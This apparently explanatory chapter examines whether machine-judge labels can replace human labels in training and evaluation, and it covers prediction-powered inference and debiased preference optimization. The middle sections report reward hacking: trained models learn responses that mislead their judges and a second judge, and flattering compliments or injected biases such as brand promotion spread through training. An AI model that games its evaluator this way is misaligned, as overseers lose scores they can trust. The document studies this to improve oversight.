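With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels trained classifiers about as well as human labels did. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels gave better results on three of the four classifiers, at less than a tenth of the cost. But each human training label came from a single crowdworker, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha 0.43 to 0.49). The study therefore supports replacing a single crowdworker per comment with GPT-5.2, but we can't tell from it how GPT-5.2 would compare with a panel or with experts.

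The classifiers also made different errors. Those trained on human labels wrongly flagged about 2.1 comments for every hostile one they missed. The ratio was the same for GPT-5.2's large set but 3.2 for Qwen's. Machine labels made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, the classifiers made 2–14% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2 and 21–39% for Qwen. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence decisions would therefore miss more of the mistakes.

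Some errors were concentrated in particular topics. The share of comments about border control labelled anti-immigrant was 49 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for people, and 55 points higher for Qwen. The wording of the task also affected the labels. When a single overall question replaced the two separate ones, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition instead of 34%, which was close to the human rate.

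### The argument for replacement

These results suggest a simple argument:

1. Machine labels agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.
2. A trained model depends on its labels only through that agreement.
3. So replacing human labels with machine labels loses little.

The first premise holds for some tasks but not others. The second is wrong more generally, and experiments by Lee and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Using PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge instead of PaLM 2 Large cut agreement with people on summaries from 78% to 63%. People still preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the larger judge, and the difference wasn't significant. On harmlessness, the judge agreed with people at most 72% of the time, but its labels produced a better model than human labels did. Agreement does matter, since labels that agreed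 more with people produced a better model in a separate test, but it only loosely predicts how good the resulting model will be.

In these cases, machine judgments work better than their agreement with human judgments would suggest, perhaps because random errors largely cancel out over many labels. Rare systematic errors barely change agreement, but they can do much more damage than random ones because training makes them common.

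For example, suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers end with an irrelevant compliment. People always prefer the answer without one, but the reward model fitted to the judge's verdicts scores an answer one point higher if it has one. About 2% of pairs contain exactly one such answer. The judge agrees with people on 27% of these pairs instead of, say, its usual 80%, which lowers its overall agreement by about one percentage point.

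If a model is trained on this reward under the penalised objective described earlier, and the answers otherwise score alike, the best policy multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 this is about 22,000, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 222 to 1, so more than 99% of the trained model's answers would contain the compliment. Training may stop well before this point, but it pushes in that direction. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues trained their assistant too long, it began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

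The hate-speech study couldn't reveal this problem because its classifiers learned to reproduce labels on a fixed set of comments, and their training didn't search for new comments that the judge would mislabel.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the second premise more directly. They treated the verdicts of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. After training, the two kinds differed only slightly in their agreement with the large model. But when the researchers used the judges to train other models, those trained against the immediate judges received rising scores from those judges and falling scores from the large model, while those trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with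 both.

The models behind the second result had learned to write responses that misled the judges instead of answering the requests well. The researchers discovered this only when they read the outputs, because the scores had suggested success. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. In a creative-writing test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, one small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. People didn't judge the outputs systematically, so the experiment doesn't measure how far the models drifted from human preferences. But it shows that training with judges that have similar agreement rates can produce very different models, and that checking the outputs with a second machine judge may not reveal that training has gone wrong.

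### Exploiting human labels

A defender of replacing human judgments with machine ones can reply that training exploits the errors in human labels too. For example, models became evasive when trained on labels from the crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a problem that can arise even when the labeller makes no mistakes.

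In one study, researchers built a model whose better answers tended to mention "AI", whether or not it was relevant, while its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. This pattern did not come from a preference for the word itself, since GPT-4.1 usually preferred the version without "AI" when two answers were otherwise similar. A survey of people produced a similar pattern, with the word appearing only in the preferred answer in 36% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 1.3%.

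The labels recorded which answer was better but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality. After training, nearly all of the generative model's answers contained the word, up from 19% before. In other tests, Hahm and colleagues trained models so that their better answers promoted a brand or claimed that one sex was superior. These biases also became more common when the researchers sampled up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

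Selecting answers with an unbiased external reward model didn't solve the problem, because the better answers it selected still contained the bias. Repeating the process with fresh labels eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but quality also improved more slowly. The effect disappeared when Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased answers equally good. They had deliberately linked quality to bias, and they leave open how often such a link occurs in ordinary training.

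The reply shows that human labels aren't a safe default, but the second premise still fails, for human labels as well as machine ones. Replacement depends instead on the premise that training on machine labels gives results at least as good as training on human ones. Agreement between the two kinds of label on existing outputs can't establish this. The best test is to train separate models on each kind and have people judge them, as Lee and colleagues did. Their results favour replacement, but only for the models, tasks and amount of training they tried. The amount of training matters because a longer run gives a model more opportunity to learn outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly.

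### Fine-grained perception and expertise

The case for human labels is stronger when judging requires close perception. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 preference pairs for questions about images and videos. They used human annotators because they found that models missed small differences between answers. More than 50 annotators worked for up to two months, and eight specialists checked the results. A question that needed a long answer about an image took annotators over eight minutes on average.

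On 170 test pairs, GPT-4o chose the answer that people preferred 74% of the time. A much smaller reward model trained on the human labels scored 85%. It did much better than GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions (93% against 69%) but slightly worse on safety (66% against 72%). The reward model had an advantage because its training data came from the same annotation project as the test pairs. On a separate test of multimodal judges, it averaged 50% against GPT-4o's 62%, so training on the human labels helped it match this project's judgments but didn't make it a better judge everywhere.

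GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges have probably narrowed the gap. In the website study described earlier, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority more than GPT-5.4 did. The hate-speech study also suggests that a recent model can replace a crowdworker on a task that depends on cultural knowledge. But neither study repeats the close comparison of images and answers that Zhang's annotators made. Running a current model on the same 170 pairs would be a better test, preferably with new human labels so that the result doesn't depend on the original annotators' habits.

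A machine judge can also reward a fluent answer without noticing an error that an expert would catch. Lee and colleagues argue that in medicine, law and employment, where mistakes can seriously harm people, trained experts following strict policies should remain the gold standard. Machine labels might still be useful for training in these fields, but experts would have to judge the result.

### The work left for people

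Someone still has to write the standard, and small choices in it affect thousands of labels. When the constitutional models became too harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, which seemed to help. They argue that a short list of principles is easier to examine than tens of thousands of labels whose combined effect nobody can summarise. But they chose their own principles informally, and thought a wider group should help write future ones.

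People also need to check a random sample of the judge's labels, which can reveal errors such as the false alarms about border control. Later sections explain how to correct for these errors statistically. The sample should include confident verdicts, since a confident judge can still be wrong. People should also read the trained model's outputs, especially the highest-scoring ones, where it is easiest to see whether the model is exploiting the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the misleading responses by reading them, after the scores had suggested that training was going well.

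Finally, people have to settle disputes about what the standard means. Hakimi and colleagues give the example of a comment that reads "we take people as they are", followed by a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a German term for a dominant national culture that newcomers are expected to adopt. The writer could be mocking tolerance or mocking the demand to assimilate. The classifiers, whether trained on human labels or on either model's labels, all confidently gave the same answer, contradicting the human majority. Hakimi and colleagues suggest asking experts to decide on contested topics like this. If the meaning isn't clear from the comment alone, the experts may need to see the video it replied to or add a category for unclear cases.

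## Measuring a model with many machine labels and a few human ones

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. It has 10,500 pairs of answers, enough money to have people label 500 of them chosen at random, and a machine judge that can label every pair. People prefer A in 55% of the 500 pairs they label. The judge picks A in 61% of those same pairs and in 62% of the other 10,000.

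The team could report the judge's 62%. With 10,000 labels, the random error in that figure is only about half a percentage point, but on the shared pairs the judge picks A 6 points more often than people do. The human figure of 55% has no such bias, but with 500 labels its 95% confidence interval runs from 50.6% to 59.4%, so A's lead could be close to zero.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions, for instance of protein structures. It builds on an old technique from survey statistics. A follow-up paper added a weight, λ, which controls how much the machine labels count:

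estimate = human mean on n pairs + λ × (machine mean on N further pairs − machine mean on the n pairs)

Here n is 500 and N is 10,000. Setting λ = 1, as in the first published version of the method, gives an estimate of 55 + (62 − 61) = 56%. Setting λ = 0 gives the human mean, 55%. The same idea works for medians, regression coefficients and the gradients used in training, which the next section covers.

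### Why the judge's bias cancels

The 500 pairs are a random sample, so the judge's expected share for A is the same on them as on the other 10,000. The difference between the two machine means is then zero on average, so adding any fixed multiple of it does not change the estimate on average. The judge's bias towards A raises both means equally, so it cancels in the difference.

This holds however poor the judge is. If it always picked A, both machine means would be 100%, and the estimate would equal the human mean. If it picked at random, the two machine means would differ by a small random amount, which would add noise to the estimate without biasing it.

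The argument depends on people labelling a random sample of pairs, rather than the pairs where the judge looks unsure. The team also shouldn't use the 500 human labels to write the judge's prompt, because the judge would then do better on those pairs than on the rest. The method estimates what these annotators would have said about all the pairs, including any mistakes they share.

Each new model needs its own human labels, because a judge's bias can change from one model to the next. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge supplies the answer key for 100 true-or-false questions and gets 80 right. Model X answers those 80 correctly and 5 more, while model Y answers those 80 correctly and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a model right only when the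 model makes the same mistake. X therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and Y scores 80 + 10 = 90, although X answered 85 questions correctly and Y answered 90.

### Finding the best weight

Let Y be 1 if people prefer A in a pair and 0 if they prefer B, and let F be the judge's verdict on the same scale. We can rewrite the estimate as the average of Y − λF over the n pairs, plus λ times the average of F over the N others. The two groups are independent, so their variances add:

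variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n + λ² Var(F) / N

The covariance, Cov(Y, F), measures how far the two verdicts move together. Here it is the share of pairs in which both favour A, minus the share we would expect if the verdicts were unrelated. The variance is a quadratic in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)]

If the judge agrees with people on 80% of the 500 pairs, the verdicts must divide like this:

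| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 240 | 35 | 275 |
| People prefer B | 65 | 160 | 225 |
| Total | 305 | 195 | 500 |

Var(Y) is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and Var(F) is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. Y and F agree on A in 48% of pairs, so their covariance is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.61 = 0.1445. The best weight is 0.1445 / (1.05 × 0.238), or about 0.58.

This number comes mainly from how closely people's choices follow the judge's. People prefer A in 79% of the pairs where the judge picks A, and in 18% of those where it picks B. So if the judge picks A one percentage point more often in one group of pairs than in another, we should expect people to pick it only about 0.61 points more often. The factor 1 + n/N lowers this slightly because the machine mean on the 10,000 pairs also has some random error. With λ = 1, the team would move its estimate by a full point for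 each point of difference in the judge's rates, which is too much.

The table below gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for this judge and for a worse one that agrees with people on 68% of pairs. It also gives the effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own.

| Method | Standard error at 80% agreement | Worth in human labels | Standard error at 68% agreement | Worth in human labels |
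|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 2.2 points | 500 | 2.2 points | 500 |
| λ = 1 | 2.0 points | 594 | 2.6 points | 377 |
| Best λ (0.58 or 0.34) | 1.8 points | 755 | 2.1 points | 565 |

With the better judge and the best λ, the estimate is 55.6%, with a 95% interval of 52.0% to 59.1%. The estimate has barely changed, but the team can now be more confident that A is ahead. With the worse judge and λ = 1, the machine labels add more noise than they remove, so the team would have done better to ignore them. In this example, λ = 1 helps only if agreement exceeds about 76%.

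### What a judge's verdicts are worth

Putting the best λ back into the variance gives a short formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts, which is their covariance divided by the square root of Var(Y) × Var(F). For the better judge, ρ is 0.60. With 1,000 machine labels instead of 10,000, the effective sample size would be about 655 rather than 755, and with an unlimited supply it would reach only 775. After the first few thousand, extra machine labels barely increase the effective sample size in this example. With an unlimited supply, the effective sample size is the number of human labels multiplied by 1 / (1 − ρ²), so a correlation of about 0.71 is needed to make each human label count as two.

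A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to this correlation. The judge that called every answer safe agreed with people 95% of the time, but it saved no human labels because its verdicts never varied. A judge that called a random 5% of those answers unsafe would also save none. It would count the right number of unsafe answers, but we would need human labels to know that.

Of the two judges with 80% agreement compared earlier, the one biased towards length is much worse than the one with random errors when used alone. But after correction with unlimited machine labels, the length-biased judge multiplies the value of each human label by 1.75, while the judge with random errors multiplies it by only 1.56. The correction can remove a consistent bias, but it can't recover information that the judge never had. When the length-biased judge picks Y, it is always right, so human labels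 only have to resolve the pairs in which it picks X.

A judge can also give the probability that people will prefer A, or a rating from 1 to 5, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the same formula for λ applies. With ratings, a single weight may work badly, because the gap between a 4 and a 5 might mean much more to people than the gap between a 2 and a 3. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, recommend using the labelled items to learn the average human score for each machine rating, then correcting with those averages. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than a single weight when the relationship between machine ratings and human scores was curved.

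### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for two-valued verdicts and randomly chosen human labels, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can get a lower variance from the same labels than the formula above with the best λ. The multiplier therefore never exceeds 1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is at least 50% accurate but no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with people, and the model's is the share of its answers that people mark as correct or acceptable. Under these conditions, the correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

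Suppose people accept 90 of every 100 answers from a strong model, and the machine judge agrees with people on 90 of every 100. The most useful judge with that agreement rate rejects all 10 bad answers, and its 10 errors are all good answers that it rejects. The 80 answers it accepts are then all good and need no further checking. But half of the 20 it rejects are good, and only human labels can measure that proportion. The variance that human labels must resolve falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 100 human labels used with the judge give as precise an estimate as 180 without it.

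The proof uses calculus to find the judge error rates that give the largest correlation under these conditions. The correlation is largest when the judge catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as there are failures. The multiplier is then twice the model's score, so it approaches 2 only as the model and the judge both approach perfection. A strong model's failures are rare, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model will miss some of them or mix them with false alarms.

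A better judge raises the limit, for instance to 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model. This can happen when judging is easier than answering, as when the judge has a reference solution, or when a team uses a strong judge to evaluate a small, cheap model. It's less likely for a new model that is better than every available judge, which is the case that most concerned Dorner and colleagues.

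They also measured the multiplier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. It exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its chosen answers raised the multiplier, and brought it slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B as well. In many cases it was far below 2. These models are now old, but the theorem also applies to current ones, because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test.

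Dividing the questions by subject might get around this limit, because a judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, its sample-efficiency factor never exceeded 2 in any subject. When those models judged GPT-4, Claude exceeded 2 in only six subjects and Llama in only one.

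### Whether the limit covers preferences

Dorner and colleagues include comparisons between models in their theorem, with the win rate as the model's score. The theorem's condition then requires the judge's agreement with people to be no higher than the win rate, but it is often higher. In the opening example, agreement is 80% and the win rate is 55%, so the limit doesn't apply. A 55% win rate means the two models are about equally good, not that A fails at 45% of its tasks, and it is little evidence of whether the judge is weaker than A. The more general version of the theorem, which allows for better judges, would set the limit in this example at 4.5.

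Preference judges rarely get near that ceiling because people disagree with each other, which makes it hard for a judge to match their labels more than 85% of the time. In an even contest where the judge errs equally often in both directions, the multiplier is 1 / [4r(1 − r)], where r is the agreement rate. That gives 1.15 at 68% agreement, 1.56 at 80% and 2 at about 85%. Under the earlier assumption that each rater matches the majority on 85% of items, even a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a single person's label only 85% of the time, for a multiplier of 1.96, because it couldn't predict when that person would differ from the majority.

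The team could reduce this noise by collecting several votes per pair and using the majority as the label, but each label would then cost several times as much. Dorner and colleagues used majority votes in their test on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The multiplier was below 2 for all six models, though close to 2 for some. So 2 is a reasonable upper estimate for preferences too, even though the theorem often doesn't guarantee it.

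### When there are too few labels to tune

The best λ depends on the covariance between human and machine verdicts, which the team has to estimate from the same small set of human labels. The paper that introduced λ claimed that tuning always improves on human labels alone, because λ can shrink to zero when the judge is useless. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true only for large samples. In a small sample, the estimated λ is rarely exactly zero even when the judge is useless, and a nonzero λ then adds noise.

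Mani and colleagues calculate how high the correlation must be for tuning to help. If the labels follow a normal distribution and machine labels are unlimited, it must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That is 0.24 with 20 human labels, 0.14 with 50 and 0.04 with 500. The formula for yes-or-no verdicts is more complicated, but they suggest using the normal case as a rule of thumb. The judges in the opening example have correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, so with 500 human labels the team can tune λ safely.

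Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate causes two other problems. First, it makes the estimate slightly biased. By their formula, the bias in the opening example would be 0.03 points with 500 labels, but 0.7 points with 20. Second, it makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. The standard calculation treats λ as fixed, so it always gives an interval at least as narrow as the one from human labels alone, even when the machine labels have made the estimate worse. On a dataset of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels, less often than those from human labels alone.

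Cross-fitting is the usual remedy. The team splits the human labels in half, chooses λ on each half and applies it to the other, then averages the two estimates. This removes the bias and brings the intervals' actual coverage closer to the stated level, but each λ comes from half as many labels, so the required correlation rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels.

Even with a completely useless judge, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by only 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% with 20 labels and 0.4% with 500. A team with only a few dozen labels could also fix λ in advance, perhaps at the value from an earlier comparison of similar models. The estimate would then stay exactly unbiased, and a poor choice of λ would only make it less precise.

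### Correcting the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard solution, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, is to measure the test's false positive and false negative rates and use them to correct the share of positive results. A machine judge makes the same two kinds of error. In the table of 500 pairs above, it picks A in 65 of the 225 pairs where people prefer B, a false positive rate of 29%, and picks B in 35 of the 275 where they prefer A, a false negative rate of 13%.

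We can solve the earlier formula for the judge's reported share, p, to find the true human share, θ. If q1 is one minus the false negative rate and q0 is one minus the false positive rate, then

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

With p = 0.62, q0 = 0.711 and q1 = 0.873, the estimate is 0.331 / 0.584, or 56.7%. This is close to the other estimates, but its standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for human labels alone. With the judge that agrees on 68% of pairs, the standard error is 6.2 points.

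Part of the problem is dividing by q0 + q1 − 1, which approaches zero as the judge gets closer to guessing, so small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in θ. The method also uses the human labels only to measure the judge, ignoring that people preferred A in 275 of the 500 pairs. Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is higher than that of prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, unless the judge is perfect. They also show that modelling the error rates can match the precision of the best λ in large samples, when a fuller statistical model fits the error rates and the win rate together using all the labels.

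Because error-rate correction needs only the two rates, a team could in principle measure them once and reuse them for a model with a very different win rate, as long as the rates stay the same. But the rates may change from one model to another. On Fiedler's biology questions, the same judge was far more accurate about one model's answers than about another's.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They treated a random 10% as the human labels, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave 90% confidence intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 with λ = 1 and 76 to 96 with error-rate correction. The uncorrected judges gave narrow intervals, but in three of the six pairings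 of judge and rival, the intervals never contained the true win rate.

However, the comparison did not include an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 human labels in a fairly even contest, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, which is narrower than any of the corrected intervals. The experiment is good evidence for preferring tuned prediction-powered inference to error-rate correction, but it doesn't show that the machine labels helped.

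### GPT-5.2 and LMArena votes

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, compared the methods with human labels alone. They used a larger set of votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with 39,716 comparisons among 70 models after they removed ties. GPT-5.2 read each prompt and both answers and chose a winner, and it agreed with people 68.34% of the time.

They then estimated the win rate of one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, which had won 76.0% of its 5,360 comparisons. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 100 to 500 comparisons with human labels and another 1,000 or 2,000 with only machine labels, and measured how far each method's estimate was from 76.0%. The tuned method's estimates were only slightly more accurate than those from the human labels alone.

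On these comparisons GPT-5.2 agreed with people 72.05% of the time. This is higher than its overall rate, but GPT-4-1106-Preview won so often that a rule of always choosing it would have agreed with people 76% of the time. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the human ones was only 0.18. By the formula above, 500 human labels and 2,000 machine labels would be worth about 514 human labels, and an unlimited number of machine labels would raise this only to 517. With λ = 1, the machine labels would have made the estimate worse. Agreement is also below the win rate, so the factor-of-two limit applies, but the low correlation restricts the gain far more.

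Xu and Sun did better by filtering the machine labels. A judge's verdicts may be informative on some kinds of prompt and misleading on others, and a single λ averages over both. In an extreme case, if a judge usually agrees with people about factual questions and usually disagrees about jokes, the overall correlation could be zero, which would make the best λ zero too. Using the machine labels only for the factual questions would recover some of the information. Filtering doesn't introduce bias if the team applies the same filter to pairs with and without human labels, because the expected difference between the two machine averages is still zero.

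For the LMArena votes, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and used GPT-5.2's verdicts only where a classifier predicted agreement. The resulting estimates were clearly more accurate than those of every other method they tried, at every sample size. But training such a classifier requires human labels, and a fair estimate of how many labels the method saves would have to count them. The approach looks most useful for a platform that already has thousands of old votes and wants to evaluate new models with fewer.

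### Rankings from adaptively chosen comparisons

A leaderboard has to compare many models at once, and even large platforms have too few votes to separate them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, because of statistical uncertainty, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

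To use votes efficiently, platforms choose each comparison based on earlier results. They may pair closely matched models more often, or give new models extra comparisons. The human labels are then no longer the simple random sample that the methods above assume. The choice of comparisons can also distort the ranking. If real preferences don't quite fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores will fit the frequently shown pairs best. Two platforms with identical visitors could then publish different rankings just because they chose different comparisons, no matter how many votes they collected.

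Sargent and colleagues correct for the uneven selection of model pairs by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability that the platform chose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 50% chance of selection counts twice, and a vote on a pair with a 5% chance counts 20 times. Every pair then has equal influence on average. The platform must record the selection probabilities as it collects votes, because the weights are calculated from them.

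The method uses the machine labels in much the same way as before. The judge predicts the human preference for every pair of models on a large set of prompts without votes. The method adds these predictions to the votes and subtracts the judge's predictions for the comparisons that people did vote on, weighted in the same way as the votes. It then finds the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the combined data. Each pair of models has its own λ, so the judge can count for more on the pairs where it predicts people's preferences well. In large samples, the resulting scores are at least as precise overall as those from the votes alone.

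A good judge also lets the platform choose fewer pairs at random and favour those that are cheaper to run. In experiments with synthetic data, this cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without loss of precision. That figure depends on the prices and judges that Sargent and colleagues simulated, and it measures money rather than human labels, so it doesn't conflict with the factor-of-two limit. They also prove that the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect. If it stopped showing a pair of models to people, it would have no new votes to check the judge's predictions for that pair.

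## Training a model on machine labels corrected by human ones

A win rate is a single number, and a team can correct it once, after collecting all the labels. Training instead uses labels over many small steps, each adjusting the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, in a language model or reward model. At each step, the training program takes a batch of labelled pairs and computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

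Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one preference pair contributes

(predicted probability − label) × slope

to the gradient. The label is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer and 0 if the judge prefers the second. The slope shows how the gap between the two scores responds to each parameter. Suppose the model gives the first answer a 60% chance of winning. A human label of 1 makes the bracket −0.4, so the step widens the gap in that answer's favour. A machine label of 0 makes it 0.6, so the step narrows the gap. The slopes usually change as the model learns, which means that a correction measured at the start of training goes out of date. The human labels have to measure the judge's errors again at every step.

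### Pooling and correcting

The simplest way to use both human and machine labels is to pool them and treat them alike. But if people labelled 5% of the pairs, the pooled gradient keeps 95% of the judge's average error, and adding more machine labels raises that share.

A corrected gradient applies the formula from the previous section to gradients instead of win rates:

gradient = human gradient on n pairs + λ × (machine gradient on N other pairs − machine gradient on the n pairs)

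The "human gradient" is the average gradient computed from human labels, and the "machine gradient" is the average computed from machine labels. The bracketed term is zero on average, so the judge's bias cancels for any λ. PP-SSL, a method from 2025, adjusts λ during training to reduce the noise.

Some noise always remains. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that even with the best λ and unlimited machine labels, the variance of the corrected gradient can't fall below S/n, where

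S = σ² − C²/σ_f² = σ²(1 − ρ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the human gradient for a single pair, σ_f² is the variance of the machine gradient, and C and ρ are their covariance and correlation. So S is the variance that remains after using the machine gradient to predict the human one. The same limit applies to win rates. If ρ is 0.6, a batch with 16 human labels gives a gradient about as precise as 25 human labels would alone, no matter how many machine labels the team adds.

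### A framework for biased AI feedback

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, describe human and machine labels as draws from two preference mechanisms. For each prompt and pair of answers, people and the machine judge each have a probability of preferring the first answer. The judge is biased wherever the two probabilities differ. The framework also allows the human-labelled pairs to come from a different model than the machine-labelled ones, for example when a team reuses an old public dataset.

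Their main method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), corrects the loss of ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO):

corrected loss = machine-label loss on N pairs − weighted average over n pairs of (machine-label loss − human-label loss)

This is the correction above with λ = 1, plus weights that make the human-labelled pairs resemble the machine-labelled ones. If the newer model is twice as likely as the older one to write the first answer and three times as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6.

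The guarantee for DDPO limits how far the trained model's average true reward can fall short of the best achievable. The limit is proportional to

1/(βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × error in the pair weights].

In this formula, v measures the complexity of the class of models, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and β is how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. A disagreement rate of 10% shrinks the human-label term as much as collecting ten times as many human labels without the judge would, while a rate of 40% is equivalent to only 2.5 times as many. Even a judge as good as another annotator would disagree with people fairly often, since OpenAI's contractors disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons.

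The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward that the trained model can represent. It also assumes that the starting model gives every answer a probability of at least ε, which is a severe condition for text. If each of an answer's 200 tokens has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−60, so ε can be no larger than that, and dividing by it makes the limit on the error enormous. The theorem therefore shows how the error depends on the labels, but a team can't use it to predict how large the error will be.

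A second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), directly estimates how often people would prefer the current policy's answers to the starting model's, without needing the Bradley-Terry formula. It has the judge compare fresh answers throughout training, and corrects the judge's estimate using human-labelled pairs reweighted to resemble the policy's current answers. The main bias term depends only on the product of the judge's errors and the errors in the weights, so small errors in both have a very small effect.

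Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO's estimate reaches the best possible precision in large samples, but only if the judge's error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. A fixed judge with a steady preference for long answers wouldn't meet this condition. The proof also requires the weights to stay within fixed limits. If training makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. DIPO caps such extreme weights to keep training stable, but some of the bias can return wherever the cap applies.

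### Testing the framework

Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels in the main experiments by flipping 40% of each dataset's original labels at random, not by using an AI judge. They then restored the true label on 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the pooled labels and with DPO on all the true labels.

Two small models wrote the text: GPT-Neo 125M wrote film reviews, and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote summaries and dialogue. A sentiment classifier compared the reviews with those from the starting model. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries and most of the dialogue with reference answers. In another dialogue test, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the machine labels, while labels from the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for the human ones. Qwen3-30B also judged the results. The table gives win rates. Its summaries and dialogue were generated at a low temperature (little randomness).

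| Task | Source of "human" labels | DPO on pooled labels | DDPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries of forum posts | people | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | people | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model as judge | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO clearly beat pooling in every row. DIPO's results were more mixed, and the "human" labels in its tests all came from models. On summaries, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% for the equivalent method with pooled labels. An older method with no correction won 73.1%, but giving the "human" labels extra weight raised DIPO's figure to 77.6%.

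However, the experiments left out the most useful baseline, training on the 20% of true labels alone. DPO starts by predicting 50% for every pair, so we can estimate the variance of its first gradient. With only the true labels, the variance is proportional to 0.25/n. With DDPO's correction, it is proportional to 0.4/n + 0.25/N, because the two labels differ on 40% of pairs. There were four times as many machine-labelled pairs (N) as human-labelled ones (n), so the correction makes the variance about 1.85 times as large. DDPO may therefore have beaten pooling mainly by preventing bad labels from doing harm, and the true labels alone might have done just as well.

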